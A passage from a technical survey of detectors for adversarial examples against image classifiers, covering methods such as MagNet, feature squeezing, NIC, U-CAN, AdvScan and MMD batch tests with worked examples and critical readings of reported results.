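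MagNet also passes the images it accepts through an autoencoder to try to repair them before classification. The published results count a success if MagNet either flags an attacked image or classifies it correctly, so they are not detection rates. On this measure, MagNet succeeded on more than 99% of MNIST images in nine of ten tests, and on 92.0% in the tenth, which used the L0 version of CW. Some tests were very easy. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the MNIST classifier still labelled 96.8% of images correctly without any defence.

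CW is a better test because it fooled the undefended classifier every time. On CIFAR-10, MagNet succeeded on 93.7% of images for the L2 version, 83.0% for L∞ and 77.5% for L0. When Meng and Chen raised the L2 attack's confidence, its perturbations grew, so MagNet repaired fewer images and flagged more. Combined success dipped at intermediate confidence levels but stayed above 80%.

The defence lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%. The 2.5% false alarm rate can't account for the whole loss, so the repair step probably caused some of it. Meng and Chen admit that their good results might only mean the attacks of the time were too weak.

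### PixelDefend

Reconstruction error is an indirect way to measure how unusual an image is. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, estimate the image's probability directly. They use PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the product has 3,072 factors. If a perturbation lowers every factor by 1%, the product becomes about 25 trillion times smaller. Many small changes therefore together have a large effect on the score, as they do on the classifier.

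The raw probability means little by itself, so Song and colleagues rank it against the probabilities of the N training images. The p-value is

p = (number of training images that are no more probable than the input + 1) / (N + 1).

With 50,000 training images, an input that is at least as probable as only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01. A defender who flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less should wrongly flag about 1% of clean images, but only if new clean images have the same distribution of probabilities as the training images. This condition nearly held for CIFAR-10, where the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

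Song and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. FGSM and BIM lowered the p-values most clearly. DeepFool and CW make smaller changes, and their images were harder to separate from clean ones, although their p-values were also lower than normal.

Random noise of the same maximum size also lowered the p-values, even though it hardly affected the classifier. A low p-value therefore indicates an unusual image, which a poor camera could also produce. The test also flags only improbable images, so an attack that made a picture smoother and more probable would raise its p-value and go undetected.

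The same model can also repair images by replacing each colour value with the most probable one within a fixed distance. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%.

### Feature squeezing

MagNet and PixelDefend both have to train an extra network. Xu and colleagues instead use standard image-processing operations, which they call squeezers. They reason that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that this detail gives an attacker room to work. A squeezer maps many slightly different images to the same simpler one. They tried three kinds:

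- Colour-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With i bits, it turns a value v between 0 and 1 into round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated extreme values and keeps edges sharp.
- Non-local means looks for similar patches across a larger area of the image and averages them, so that random noise cancels out.

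Rounding removes some small perturbations but enlarges others. With 4 bits, the levels are about 0.067 apart. If an attack raises a value from 0.40 to 0.42, both round to 0.400 and the change disappears. If it raises a value from 0.43 to 0.45, 0.43 rounds to 0.400 and 0.45 rounds to 0.467, so the change more than triples.

The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the original image with those for the squeezed one. Its score is the L1 distance between them:

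| Image | Probabilities before squeezing | Probabilities after squeezing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.00 = 1.20 |
| Clean | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.86, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08 |

The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so it can't exceed 2. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the largest score, because different squeezers work against different attacks.

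Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded it. For the best combination on each dataset, the threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. The attacked image in the table would therefore be flagged on CIFAR-10 but narrowly pass on ImageNet. On MNIST, a shift of 0.15% of the probability is enough to flag an image, because reducing a clean handwritten digit to black and white hardly changes the prediction.

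They generated 100 examples with each of up to eleven attacks, counting different target classes as separate attacks. Half of the data served to set the threshold and half to test it. At false positive rates of around 5%, the detection rates were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
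| CW, L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5–100% |
| CW, L∞ | 100% | 98.1–100% | 97.9–100% |
| CW, L0 | 91.1–93.8% | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7–88.5% | not tested |
| All attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The ranges cover two choices of target class. The overall figures for the two colour datasets depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of CW, which the detector caught almost every time, but it missed four out of five examples from FGSM, a much simpler attack.

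*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that CW did so badly because its changes are small enough for a little smoothing to undo. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's perturbations were about three times as large in L2 distance as those of the L2 version of CW. After median smoothing with a window of 2 × 2 pixels, the classifier labelled 38% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 83–87% of CW images.

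On CIFAR-10, this squeezer alone caught 83.6% of adversarial examples, and adding colour-depth reduction and non-local means raised the figure by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, but they reported the best combination of squeezers they found, so the attacks still influenced the design.

A fixed squeezer applies the same simplification to every image, although a busy photograph can't lose nearly all its grey levels without harm, as a handwritten digit can. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a detector with adaptive noise reduction, by Liang and colleagues, which adjusts the simplification to each image's entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, and then checks whether the predicted class changes.

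### Combining reconstruction error and prediction change

*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses MagNet's two scores jointly, calculating both the reconstruction error and the change in prediction with one small autoencoder. For CIFAR-10, it measures the change in prediction by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a component of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For ImageNet, it records only whether the predicted class changes.

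An isolation forest then tests whether the pair of scores is unusual. It consists of 100 trees that split the data at random points, and an unusual pair takes fewer splits to isolate than a typical one. Liu and colleagues fit the forest to the scores of 400 clean images.

Their measurements show why both scores are useful. For clean CIFAR-10 images, the average squared reconstruction error was 0.00051, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An FGSM perturbation that changes every value by 0.1 has an average square of 0.01, about twenty times as much, so the error is clearly higher if the autoencoder removes it. The L2 version of CW changed images by a distance of only about 0.16, which gives an average square of roughly 0.000009 over 3,072 values. Removing this perturbation completely would barely raise the error. But it would change the prediction, and for most CW examples that change was unusually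 large. PGD examples had large reconstruction errors but normal changes in prediction.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every FGSM, BIM and PGD example, 83% of DeepFool examples and 79–85% of CW examples, with a false positive rate of about 10%. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks could change each pixel value by 10% to 30% of its range. But the detector also caught every example in a separate comparison with limits of about 3% and 6% (8 and 16 levels out of 255).

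The results on ImageNet were much worse. The average detection rate was 81.64%, and only 70.51% of the images the detector flagged were adversarial. Each test used 50 clean images and about as many attacked ones, so these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 28% of clean images in most FGSM and PGD tests and 46% in the CW tests. Liu and colleagues trained the ImageNet autoencoder on just 1,000 images, which may be part of the reason.

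### Covering parts of the image

An image can also lose detail in one place at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square across the image and run the classifier at every position. They expect a clean image to keep a confident prediction with a part hidden and an adversarial one to lose it. Their score, sliding mask confidence entropy (SMCE), is the average uncertainty over all n positions:

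SMCE = (1/n) Σᵢ (−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the square at position i. For a classifier with two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.08, and probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 have an entropy of about 0.88. If three of four positions give the first result and one gives the second, the SMCE is 0.28. The default threshold is 0.1, so the detector would flag the image.

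SMCE mainly detects images for which the classifier is unsure, although Li and colleagues present it as a measure of how much the prediction fluctuates. If the classifier is certain of "gibbon" at half of the positions and certain of "panda" at the other half, every entropy is zero, and so is the SMCE. An image that gets the same unsure prediction at every position has a high score, although its prediction doesn't fluctuate. Comparing each prediction with the one for the uncovered image would fit the hypothesis better.

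The experiments used CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer residual network with 96% accuracy. Li and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged images that are adversarial) and detection rates. Because the tests had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false positive rates follow from these figures. With a square of 7 × 7 pixels, they were:

| Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
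|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% |

Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result. A defender has to choose one threshold before knowing the attack, so these results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. They are still poor for most attacks, and in the BIM test the detector wrongly flagged more than half of the clean images as adversarial.

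### Checking for the expected parts

UnMask, the object-based detector in Aldahdooh's classification, checks whether the predicted class fits what is visible in the image, without altering it. A second model identifies object parts, and the detector compares them with the parts expected of the predicted class. If the classifier labels an image "bird" but the second model finds wheels, a frame and a saddle, the detector flags the image because none of these parts are expected of a bird.

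An attacker who knows only about the classifier has no reason to target the second model, although the attack may transfer to it by chance. The method needs training images with labelled parts, which few datasets have. It also helps little when two classes have the same parts. Pandas and gibbons both have eyes, ears and four limbs, so the list of parts for an attacked panda may also fit the label "gibbon".

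### Where the comparison fails

A perturbation can be too small to raise the reconstruction error noticeably. Liu and colleagues report that MagNet detected all FGSM examples when the perturbation was limited to 32 levels out of 255, but only 3% when the limit was 16. MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 may have contributed, because its three convolutional layers never reduce the image's resolution and so may copy much of the perturbation into the output. Liu and colleagues' own autoencoder halves the resolution in the middle, which forces it to discard fine detail.

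Attacks that change only a few pixels cause a different problem because they usually change those pixels a lot. JSMA altered some CIFAR-10 values by about 0.9, far more than the 0.067 between neighbouring levels at 4 bits. The 4-bit squeezer alone detected at most 4.1% of JSMA examples. Non-local means also did badly, detecting 5–8% of examples from the L0 version of CW in one setting.

Median smoothing removes changes to isolated pixels much better than changes to neighbouring ones. If a window contains the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the version used by Xu and colleagues returns 0.3, and the extreme value disappears. But if the attack has changed two of the four pixels and the window contains 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, it returns 1.0, and the extreme value remains.

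Stronger squeezing removes more of the perturbation but also damages clean images. Median smoothing with a 2 × 2 window lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, and a 3 × 3 window lowered it on ImageNet from 69.70% to 62.10%. The system can still answer with its prediction for the original image, so this loss need not directly affect its accuracy. But squeezing also changes the predictions for clean images, so the defender has to raise the detection threshold. For the 3 × 3 window on CIFAR-10, keeping false positives near 5% required a threshold of 1.94, close to the maximum of 2, and the detection rate fell to 48.6%. Reducing each colour channel to a single bit required a threshold of 1.9997 and detected 1.3% of adversarial examples.

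The quality of the victim classifier matters for the same reason. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with one that was only 80.8% accurate, their detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% against JSMA and from 76% to 62% against PGD. A weaker classifier is unsure about many clean images, and covering part of an image makes it even less sure.

The most serious failure is that the hypothesis itself can be false. An attack that continues after the label has changed can make the wrong prediction unusually stable, as it can with dropout uncertainty. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, feature squeezing detected 8.2% of PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 8 levels and only 0.2% with a limit of 16. It also flagged 5.07% of clean images, so predictions were more stable under the stronger attack than on clean images. MagNet's reconstruction error, by contrast, catches large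 perturbations but misses small ones.

### Training the comparison on attacks

A supervised detector makes the same comparison, but it can learn to treat unusual stability as a warning, which a threshold on the size of the change can't do. Erase-and-Restore, for example, deletes random pixels, fills the gaps from their surroundings and checks how the prediction changes. It learns from adversarial examples what kind of change to look for. Liu and colleagues describe a detector by Tian and colleagues that rotates the image by several angles and applies a model trained on the resulting predictions. Such a model can use the whole pattern of predictions, including which classes gain probability and at which angles. With any supervised detector, though, the defender again has to decide which attacks to train on.

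## Models of normal activity inside the network

The comparisons in the previous section mostly use the classifier's input and output. A defender who can see inside the network can also learn how each layer normally processes clean images and flag any input that the layers process differently.

These detectors rely on the hypothesis that clean inputs of the same class follow similar paths, or sequences of activations, through the network's layers. If an attacker slightly perturbs an image of a panda so that the network labels it "gibbon", the image's path starts close to that of the original but ends with activations that produce the wrong label. Somewhere in between, it has to leave the usual path for pandas, and it reaches the "gibbon" label by a different path from the usual one for gibbons. A detector can use this departure only if clean inputs stay close to the usual paths. An odd photograph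 of a real gibbon may also take an unusual path and cause a false alarm.

All the detectors in this section need access to the network's interior except AdvScan, which measures a device's power use. Only reverse cross-entropy requires the defender to retrain the victim classifier. All but NeuroTrace are fitted on clean data alone, although some of their designers used attacked inputs to choose a threshold or a layer.

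### NIC

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, distinguish two ways in which an attack can disturb a network's activity. In the "provenance channel", small changes to the activations in one layer cause a substantially different set of neurons to become active in the next. In the "value channel", the active neurons stay much the same, but their values differ substantially from those for clean inputs. NIC has a set of models for each channel:

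1. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the activations at every layer.
2. For each layer, a one-class classifier learns the normal range of these values. A one-class classifier trains on a single kind of data, draws a boundary around it and rejects whatever falls outside. These models are the value invariants.
3. For each layer, a small added classifier learns to predict the image's class from that layer's activations, while the victim classifier's weights stay fixed. This reduces thousands of activations to one probability per class.
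4. For each pair of neighbouring layers, another one-class classifier learns which combinations of these probabilities are normal. These models are the provenance invariants.
5. For a new input, NIC combines the results of all the one-class classifiers into a joint decision.

Suppose the classifier added at one layer gives an attacked image a 70% probability of being a panda, and the classifier added at the next layer gives it an 80% probability of being a gibbon. Each result is normal by itself, since clean images of pandas often produce the first and clean images of gibbons often produce the second. But clean images rarely produce both, so a provenance invariant can detect the attack even if every value invariant misses it.

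Ma, Liu and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks with images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LFW, a set of face photographs. Seven of their eleven attacks were common ones, such as FGSM, DeepFool and CW. The other four changed the image visibly, by altering its brightness, covering a rectangle, adding specks that imitate dirt on the lens, or inserting a patch that triggers behaviour planted in the network beforehand. NIC detected more than 90% of the examples from every attack. It wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of clean images in most tests, but almost 15% on ImageNet.

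### Hidden-state mixtures, reverse cross-entropy, DNR and SFAD

I-defender, by Zheng and Hong, models the activations of the fully connected hidden layers. For each class c, it fits a Gaussian mixture to the activations h of clean images:

p(h | c) = Σₖ πₖ · N(h; μₖ, Σₖ),

where each N is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre μₖ and covariance Σₖ, and πₖ is its share of the class. It flags an input whose density is too low under the mixture for the predicted class. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector's single bell curve per class, a mixture can describe a class that falls into distinct groups, such as close-ups of gibbons' faces and distant views of gibbons in trees. Its disadvantage is that it has many more parameters to estimate from the same images.

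Pang and colleagues change the network so that clean images become easier to model. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct class and does not care how the remaining probability is spread over the others. Reverse cross-entropy training sets the opposite target, with 0 for the correct class y and an equal share for each of the other K − 1 classes. The loss is

−(1 / (K − 1)) · Σ log pⱼ, summed over all classes j other than y.

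The network learns to give the correct class the lowest logit and the other classes roughly equal logits. Reversing the sign of the logits turns it into a normal classifier. Clean images of a class have nearly the same pattern of logits, so their activations in the last hidden layer should lie closer together. The detector applies a threshold to the kernel density in that layer, as in Feinman's method. To pass the detector, an attacked image has to land in a small, dense group, which should be harder than crossing a class boundary. A defender can't add the method to an existing classifier without retraining it.

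Deep neural rejection (DNR), by Sotgiu and colleagues, trains support vector machines to recognise the classes from the activations of several late layers. Another support vector machine combines their outputs and rejects the input if no class scores high enough. Like SafetyNet, all of these machines use a kernel whose value falls with distance from the training examples. Every class therefore gets a low score in regions with no clean images, whereas a classifier with straight boundaries can be extremely confident there.

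SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues developed themselves, also trains classifiers on the last few layers. It first passes the activations through small processing blocks that include autoencoders and add noise. Each classifier has an extra output that estimates whether it should make a prediction, and SFAD rejects the input if this estimate or the class probability is too low. It also rejects the input if its final classifier predicts a different class from the victim classifier. DNR and SFAD are both trained on clean images and their class labels.

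### Contrastive auxiliary networks

Classes often overlap in a network's middle layers, because training only requires them to be separate at the output. This overlap makes small departures from normal activity hard to detect. *Pulling Back the Curtain* proposes attaching a small auxiliary network to each of these layers and training it to separate the classes. The method, called U-CAN, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

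Each auxiliary network reduces the number of channels, averages every channel over the image and scales the result to length 1, so that each image becomes a point on a sphere. Every class has a centre on the same sphere. Training uses ArcFace, a loss function from face recognition that depends on the angle θ between an image and each centre:

P(y) = exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θⱼ)), summed over all classes j other than y.

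Here y is the correct class, s is a scale factor and m is a margin that makes the task harder. Suppose an image of a gibbon lies 30° from the "gibbon" centre and 60° from the "panda" centre. The image is already closer to the correct centre, but a margin of 30° raises the first angle to 60° in the loss, making the two equal. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards its own centre, and the classes end up as compact groups with gaps between them. An attacked image that moves from one group towards another is then more likely to land in a gap, where it stands out.

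U-CAN only prepares the activations, so it needs another detector to classify them. The experiments combined it with DNR and with the original, unsupervised DkNN. The victim classifiers were a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each network was trained separately on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 45 kinds of mammals and on six ImageNet classes, giving nine classifiers.

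The table shows F1 scores (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision), averaged over the nine classifiers for perturbations of up to 8 levels out of 255. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because a few of the published averages do not match those results.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 91.0 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
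| DkNN | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| U-CAN with DkNN | 79.8 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| U-CAN with DNR | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 86.5 |

F1 makes weak detectors look better than they are. If half the images are adversarial, a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. On the three vision transformers, DNR scored about the same, between 66.4 and 68.3 against every attack, so it was practically useless. With U-CAN, DNR scored between 79.6 and 99.1 on the same networks, which is strong evidence that the auxiliary networks help.

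The comparison with feature squeezing is less convincing. On two of the VGG-16 networks, feature squeezing scored between 10.2 and 47.1 against CW and AutoAttack, when flagging every image would have scored 66.7. The search for the best threshold evidently did not include one low enough to do that. Replacing these four scores with 66.7 would raise feature squeezing's averages to about 78 or 79, still below U-CAN's but by a much smaller margin.

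U-CAN needs no attacked images for training, but its reported results use the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each network and attack. A defender could not find that threshold without examples of the attack. The experiments also had no fixed false positive rate. If misses and false alarms are equally common, an F1 of 86.6 means the detector misses about 13% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags about 13% of clean images.

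### A Few Large Shifts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, make the hypothesis more specific. They propose that an attack's effect on the activations grows suddenly at a few points in the network instead of building up evenly. To measure this, they compare a clean image x with its attacked version x′. If zₖ stands for the activations at layer k and Dₖ for their number, the average squared change is

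dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ,

and the growth from one layer to the next is dₖ₊₁ / dₖ. Suppose that the change is 0.010, 0.012, 0.011 and 0.110 at four successive layers. The growth factors are 1.2, 0.9 and 10, so the last step accounts for over 80% of their sum.

They measured these factors for four networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Harmless alterations, such as cropping, flipping and random noise, set the normal range. At least one factor exceeded this range for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest factor made up 70% of the total for attacked images.

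This supports the hypothesis but does not yet provide a detector, because a detector is never given the clean original. Yun and colleagues therefore designed two tests that work on a single input. Both need access to the victim classifier's activations but do not change its weights.

The recovery test works backwards. For several layers, a small network learns from clean images to reconstruct the layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. When an attack makes a panda look like a gibbon in the last layer, the reconstruction should resemble the earlier activations of a gibbon, while the real ones may still resemble those of a panda. The test calculates the squared reconstruction error eₖ at each of n layers and combines the errors into

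RT = (log n − H) · log(average error).

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. The first factor is zero when all errors are equal and grows as they become concentrated in one layer. With three layers, errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, while errors of 1, 1 and 4, which have the same average, give about 0.51. However, if the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a more concentrated error lowers the score.

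The recovery test can't check the logits, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. The logit-layer test covers this step by transforming the input, much as feature squeezing does. The transformations are learned, though. Each starts by leaving the image unchanged, and training on clean images adjusts it so that the activations change while the prediction stays stable. The score is the average over all transformations of

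log(H(p) · Δp / Δz),

where H(p) is the entropy of the original prediction, Δp measures how far the probabilities for the transformed image are from complete certainty in the original class, and Δz is the average change in the activations. An input scores high if its prediction is uncertain and moves a lot although its activations barely do.

To combine the tests, the detector ranks each score against the scores of clean images and converts the rank into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. It then squares the two values and adds them. For example, a recovery score higher than 99% of clean scores becomes 2.33 and a logit-layer score at the median becomes 0, so the sum of their squares is 5.4. Because of the squaring, a recovery score lower than 99% of clean scores gives the same result. The detector can therefore flag an unusually stable prediction, which feature squeezing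 misses, but it may also flag clean images that are unusually easy to classify.

The threshold comes from the scores of an additional set of clean images. With 5,000 such images and a target false positive rate of 5%, it is the 250th highest score. On another 5,000 clean images, the actual false positive rate was 5.58%.

The main tests used a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet. The table compares some of the AUROC results with those of BEYOND, a detector by He and colleagues that uses a separate, pretrained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself.

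| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery test | 0.999 | >0.999 | 0.854 | 0.943 | >0.999 | 0.922 |
| Logit-layer test | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| Both tests | 0.999 | >0.999 | 0.960 | 0.976 | >0.999 | 0.912 |
| BEYOND | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.955 |

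These are excellent results for a detector fitted only on clean images. But combining the tests does not always help. Against Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the logit-layer test did better alone, and against CW on ImageNet, each test alone did better than the two combined. The sum gives both tests the same weight, so a test that responds poorly to an attack weakens the combined result. A defender without attacked images can't tell which test to rely on.

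LID did much worse here than in earlier papers. Its AUROC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 was only 0.736, even though it had been trained on that attack.

### Functional attribution

Activations can look normal even when the processing behind them isn't, especially if an attacker has arranged this deliberately. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid activations and examine how an input's loss responds to small changes in the network's weights. If two images depend on the same parts of the network, damage to those parts should affect both. The detector works as follows:

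1. The defender collects clean images that the network is known to process normally. One part forms a trusted set, and another guides the changes to the weights.
2. Starting from the trained weights, the method takes many small, partly random steps. The loss on the second set of clean images and a pull towards the original weights keep the network close to its normal behaviour.
3. After each step, it calculates the loss for every trusted image and every test image, treating the network's original prediction as the correct label.
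4. It correlates the test image's series of losses with that of each trusted image. Low correlations indicate abnormal processing.

Suppose a trusted image of a gibbon has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 across four steps. Another real gibbon image has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, which have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the trusted image. An attacked panda image has losses of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and the correlation is only −0.14, although the network also labels this image "gibbon".

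Like NNIF, the detector by Cohen and colleagues, the method relies on influence functions. But it samples weights to avoid inverting the Hessian, its trusted images can come from outside the training set, and it needs no regression fitted on attacked inputs. It requires the network's weights and gradients, and it perturbs the weights during the test but does not retrain the classifier.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues developed the method mainly for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Their theoretical argument is that a backdoor must not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so it should depend on directions in weight space that hardly affect those inputs. Changing the weights would then affect triggered and clean inputs differently. The argument applies less well to adversarial examples, because they exploit a normally trained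 network with no planted behaviour.

The evidence on adversarial examples is limited. On an 18-layer residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for FGSM. The experiment reused the settings from the backdoor tests without tuning them to these attacks. It did not include a false positive rate or a comparison with other detectors of adversarial examples.

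These figures come from a version of the method that needs all test images at once. It converts the correlations between images into distances, arranges the images on a map with an algorithm called UMAP, and scores each test image by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted ones. Many attacked images can form their own group on the map, away from the trusted images, but a single attacked image in a stream of clean ones would have no such group. On backdoors, the version with the map scored 0.972 on a 0-to-1 measure of defence quality, while the best version that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.928. The AUROC for adversarial examples may therefore also be lower when a system must judge each image as it arrives.

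### Reading a device's power use

Some owners of a device can't see inside its network, for example because they have licensed it as a compiled program. Paul and Zuzak (2026), in *AdvScan*, detect abnormal activity from the outside. A processor's power consumption depends on the data it handles, so unusual activations should leave a trace in it. AdvScan is meant for small networks on microcontrollers and works in four steps:

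1. The defender puts a 10-ohm resistor in the device's supply line and records the voltage across it while the network processes clean inputs of each class.
2. A filter keeps only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the device's computing activity shows up.
3. One recording per class, chosen at random, serves as a template. The correlations of the other clean recordings with this template form the normal distribution for the class.
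4. For a new input, AdvScan correlates its recording with the template for the predicted class. A t-test then compares the result with the clean correlations, and AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

AdvScan fits its templates and distributions only on clean recordings, but Paul and Zuzak used a PGD example to choose which layer to record. They used the last layer throughout because it gave the lowest p-value. They also used timing signals to mark when that layer was running. The owner of a sealed program would have to work out that timing from the recording.

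AdvScan was tested on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and short spoken commands, running on two microcontrollers, against the attacks FGSM, PGD and three versions of CW. In 318,400 tests with clean and attacked inputs, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms.

The absence of false alarms is hard to reconcile with the published description of the t-test, which compares the new correlation with the average of the clean ones. One experiment used 100 clean correlations, so the uncertainty of their average is only a tenth of the spread of the individual correlations. A difference of about half a standard deviation would then be enough to flag an input, and roughly 60% of clean inputs differ from the average by at least that much. The calculation may have used the spread of the individual correlations instead, which would be the right comparison for a single new one. The near-perfect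 result deserves some caution until another group repeats the measurement.

The evidence for the underlying mechanism is also mixed. Paul and Zuzak found that handwritten zeros altered to be read as sixes had activations far from the average for clean zeros, but genuine sixes would also be far from that average. Their power measurements are more relevant because they compared the altered zeros with the template for sixes, and the altered zeros still stood out.

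### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* records each image's path through the network as a graph. Each node stands for a channel in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a fully connected layer. A node stores the average of its activations, their overall size and the share that are close to zero. The graph leaves out nodes with very low activations and connects the rest according to the network's weights. For a 20-layer residual network, each image's graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 connections.

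A graph neural network then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. In each of its three layers, every node combines its own values with the average of its neighbours' values, so information about unusual activity spreads along the connections. NeuroTrace is a supervised detector because its graph neural network trains on both clean and attacked inputs. NeuroTrace needs full access to the victim classifier's activations and weights but does not change them.

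In the main test on CIFAR-10, the detector trained on 800 clean and 800 attacked images for each attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected:

| Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.0% |
| PGD | 90.5% |
| APGD, from AutoAttack | 89.0% |
| Square Attack | 98.0% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries | 97.0% |
| SIA, which relies on transfer between models | 99.0% |

The test set for each attack had only 200 clean images, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means two false alarms, and one more or fewer could noticeably change the detection rate. The attacks could also change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, far more than an attacker needs.

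The same method perfectly separated clean from attacked inputs for two malware classifiers, each tested against one attack. The attacks changed features of programs or their behaviour, so the method can work on inputs other than images.

*NeuroTrace* compares its results with those of CIGA, an earlier detector that keeps only the nodes most important to a prediction. NeuroTrace detected 99.75% of PGD examples and CIGA detected 90.09%. But CIGA uses one-class classifiers fitted on clean inputs, while NeuroTrace was trained on examples of the attacks used in the test, so the comparison can't show whether the richer graph or the training on attacks explains NeuroTrace's higher detection rate.

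## Statistical tests against clean data

Most of the detectors described so far calculate a score, and the defender has to find a threshold for it. A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that nobody has attacked the inputs and they follow the same distribution as clean data. The defender chooses a significance level α, often 5%, and the test rejects the hypothesis only if a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur with probability α or less without an attack. α is therefore an upper limit on the false positive rate, and the defender can set it without any attacked inputs. The thresholds in Roth's noise test, by contrast, came partly from attacked images. The limit holds only while ordinary inputs keep resembling the clean data used for comparison, as is also true of PixelDefend's p-value, which follows the same logic.

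A test can examine a single input or a whole batch. A batch test can detect differences too slight to notice in any one image, because chance variation averages out over many images. But a rejection only indicates that the batch as a whole is abnormal, not which inputs are adversarial. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, suggest that an operator could still respond by slowing down traffic from the sender or passing the batch to a person. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, describe a company that buys labelled data from many annotators, some of whom may secretly work for a competitor. Testing each annotator's batch could help the company decide which annotators to trust.

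### Maximum mean discrepancy and the permutation test

Batch tests for adversarial examples mostly use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Feinman's density estimate also uses:

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²),

where γ is 1 divided by the square of the bandwidth. Identical images have a similarity of 1. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which uses MMD to compare networks, follows a common rule and sets γ to 1 divided by the square of the median distance between the data points. For clean reference images x and incoming images y,

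MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure similarity within each group, and the third measures similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, an incoming image is about as similar to the reference images as to other incoming ones, and the terms nearly cancel.

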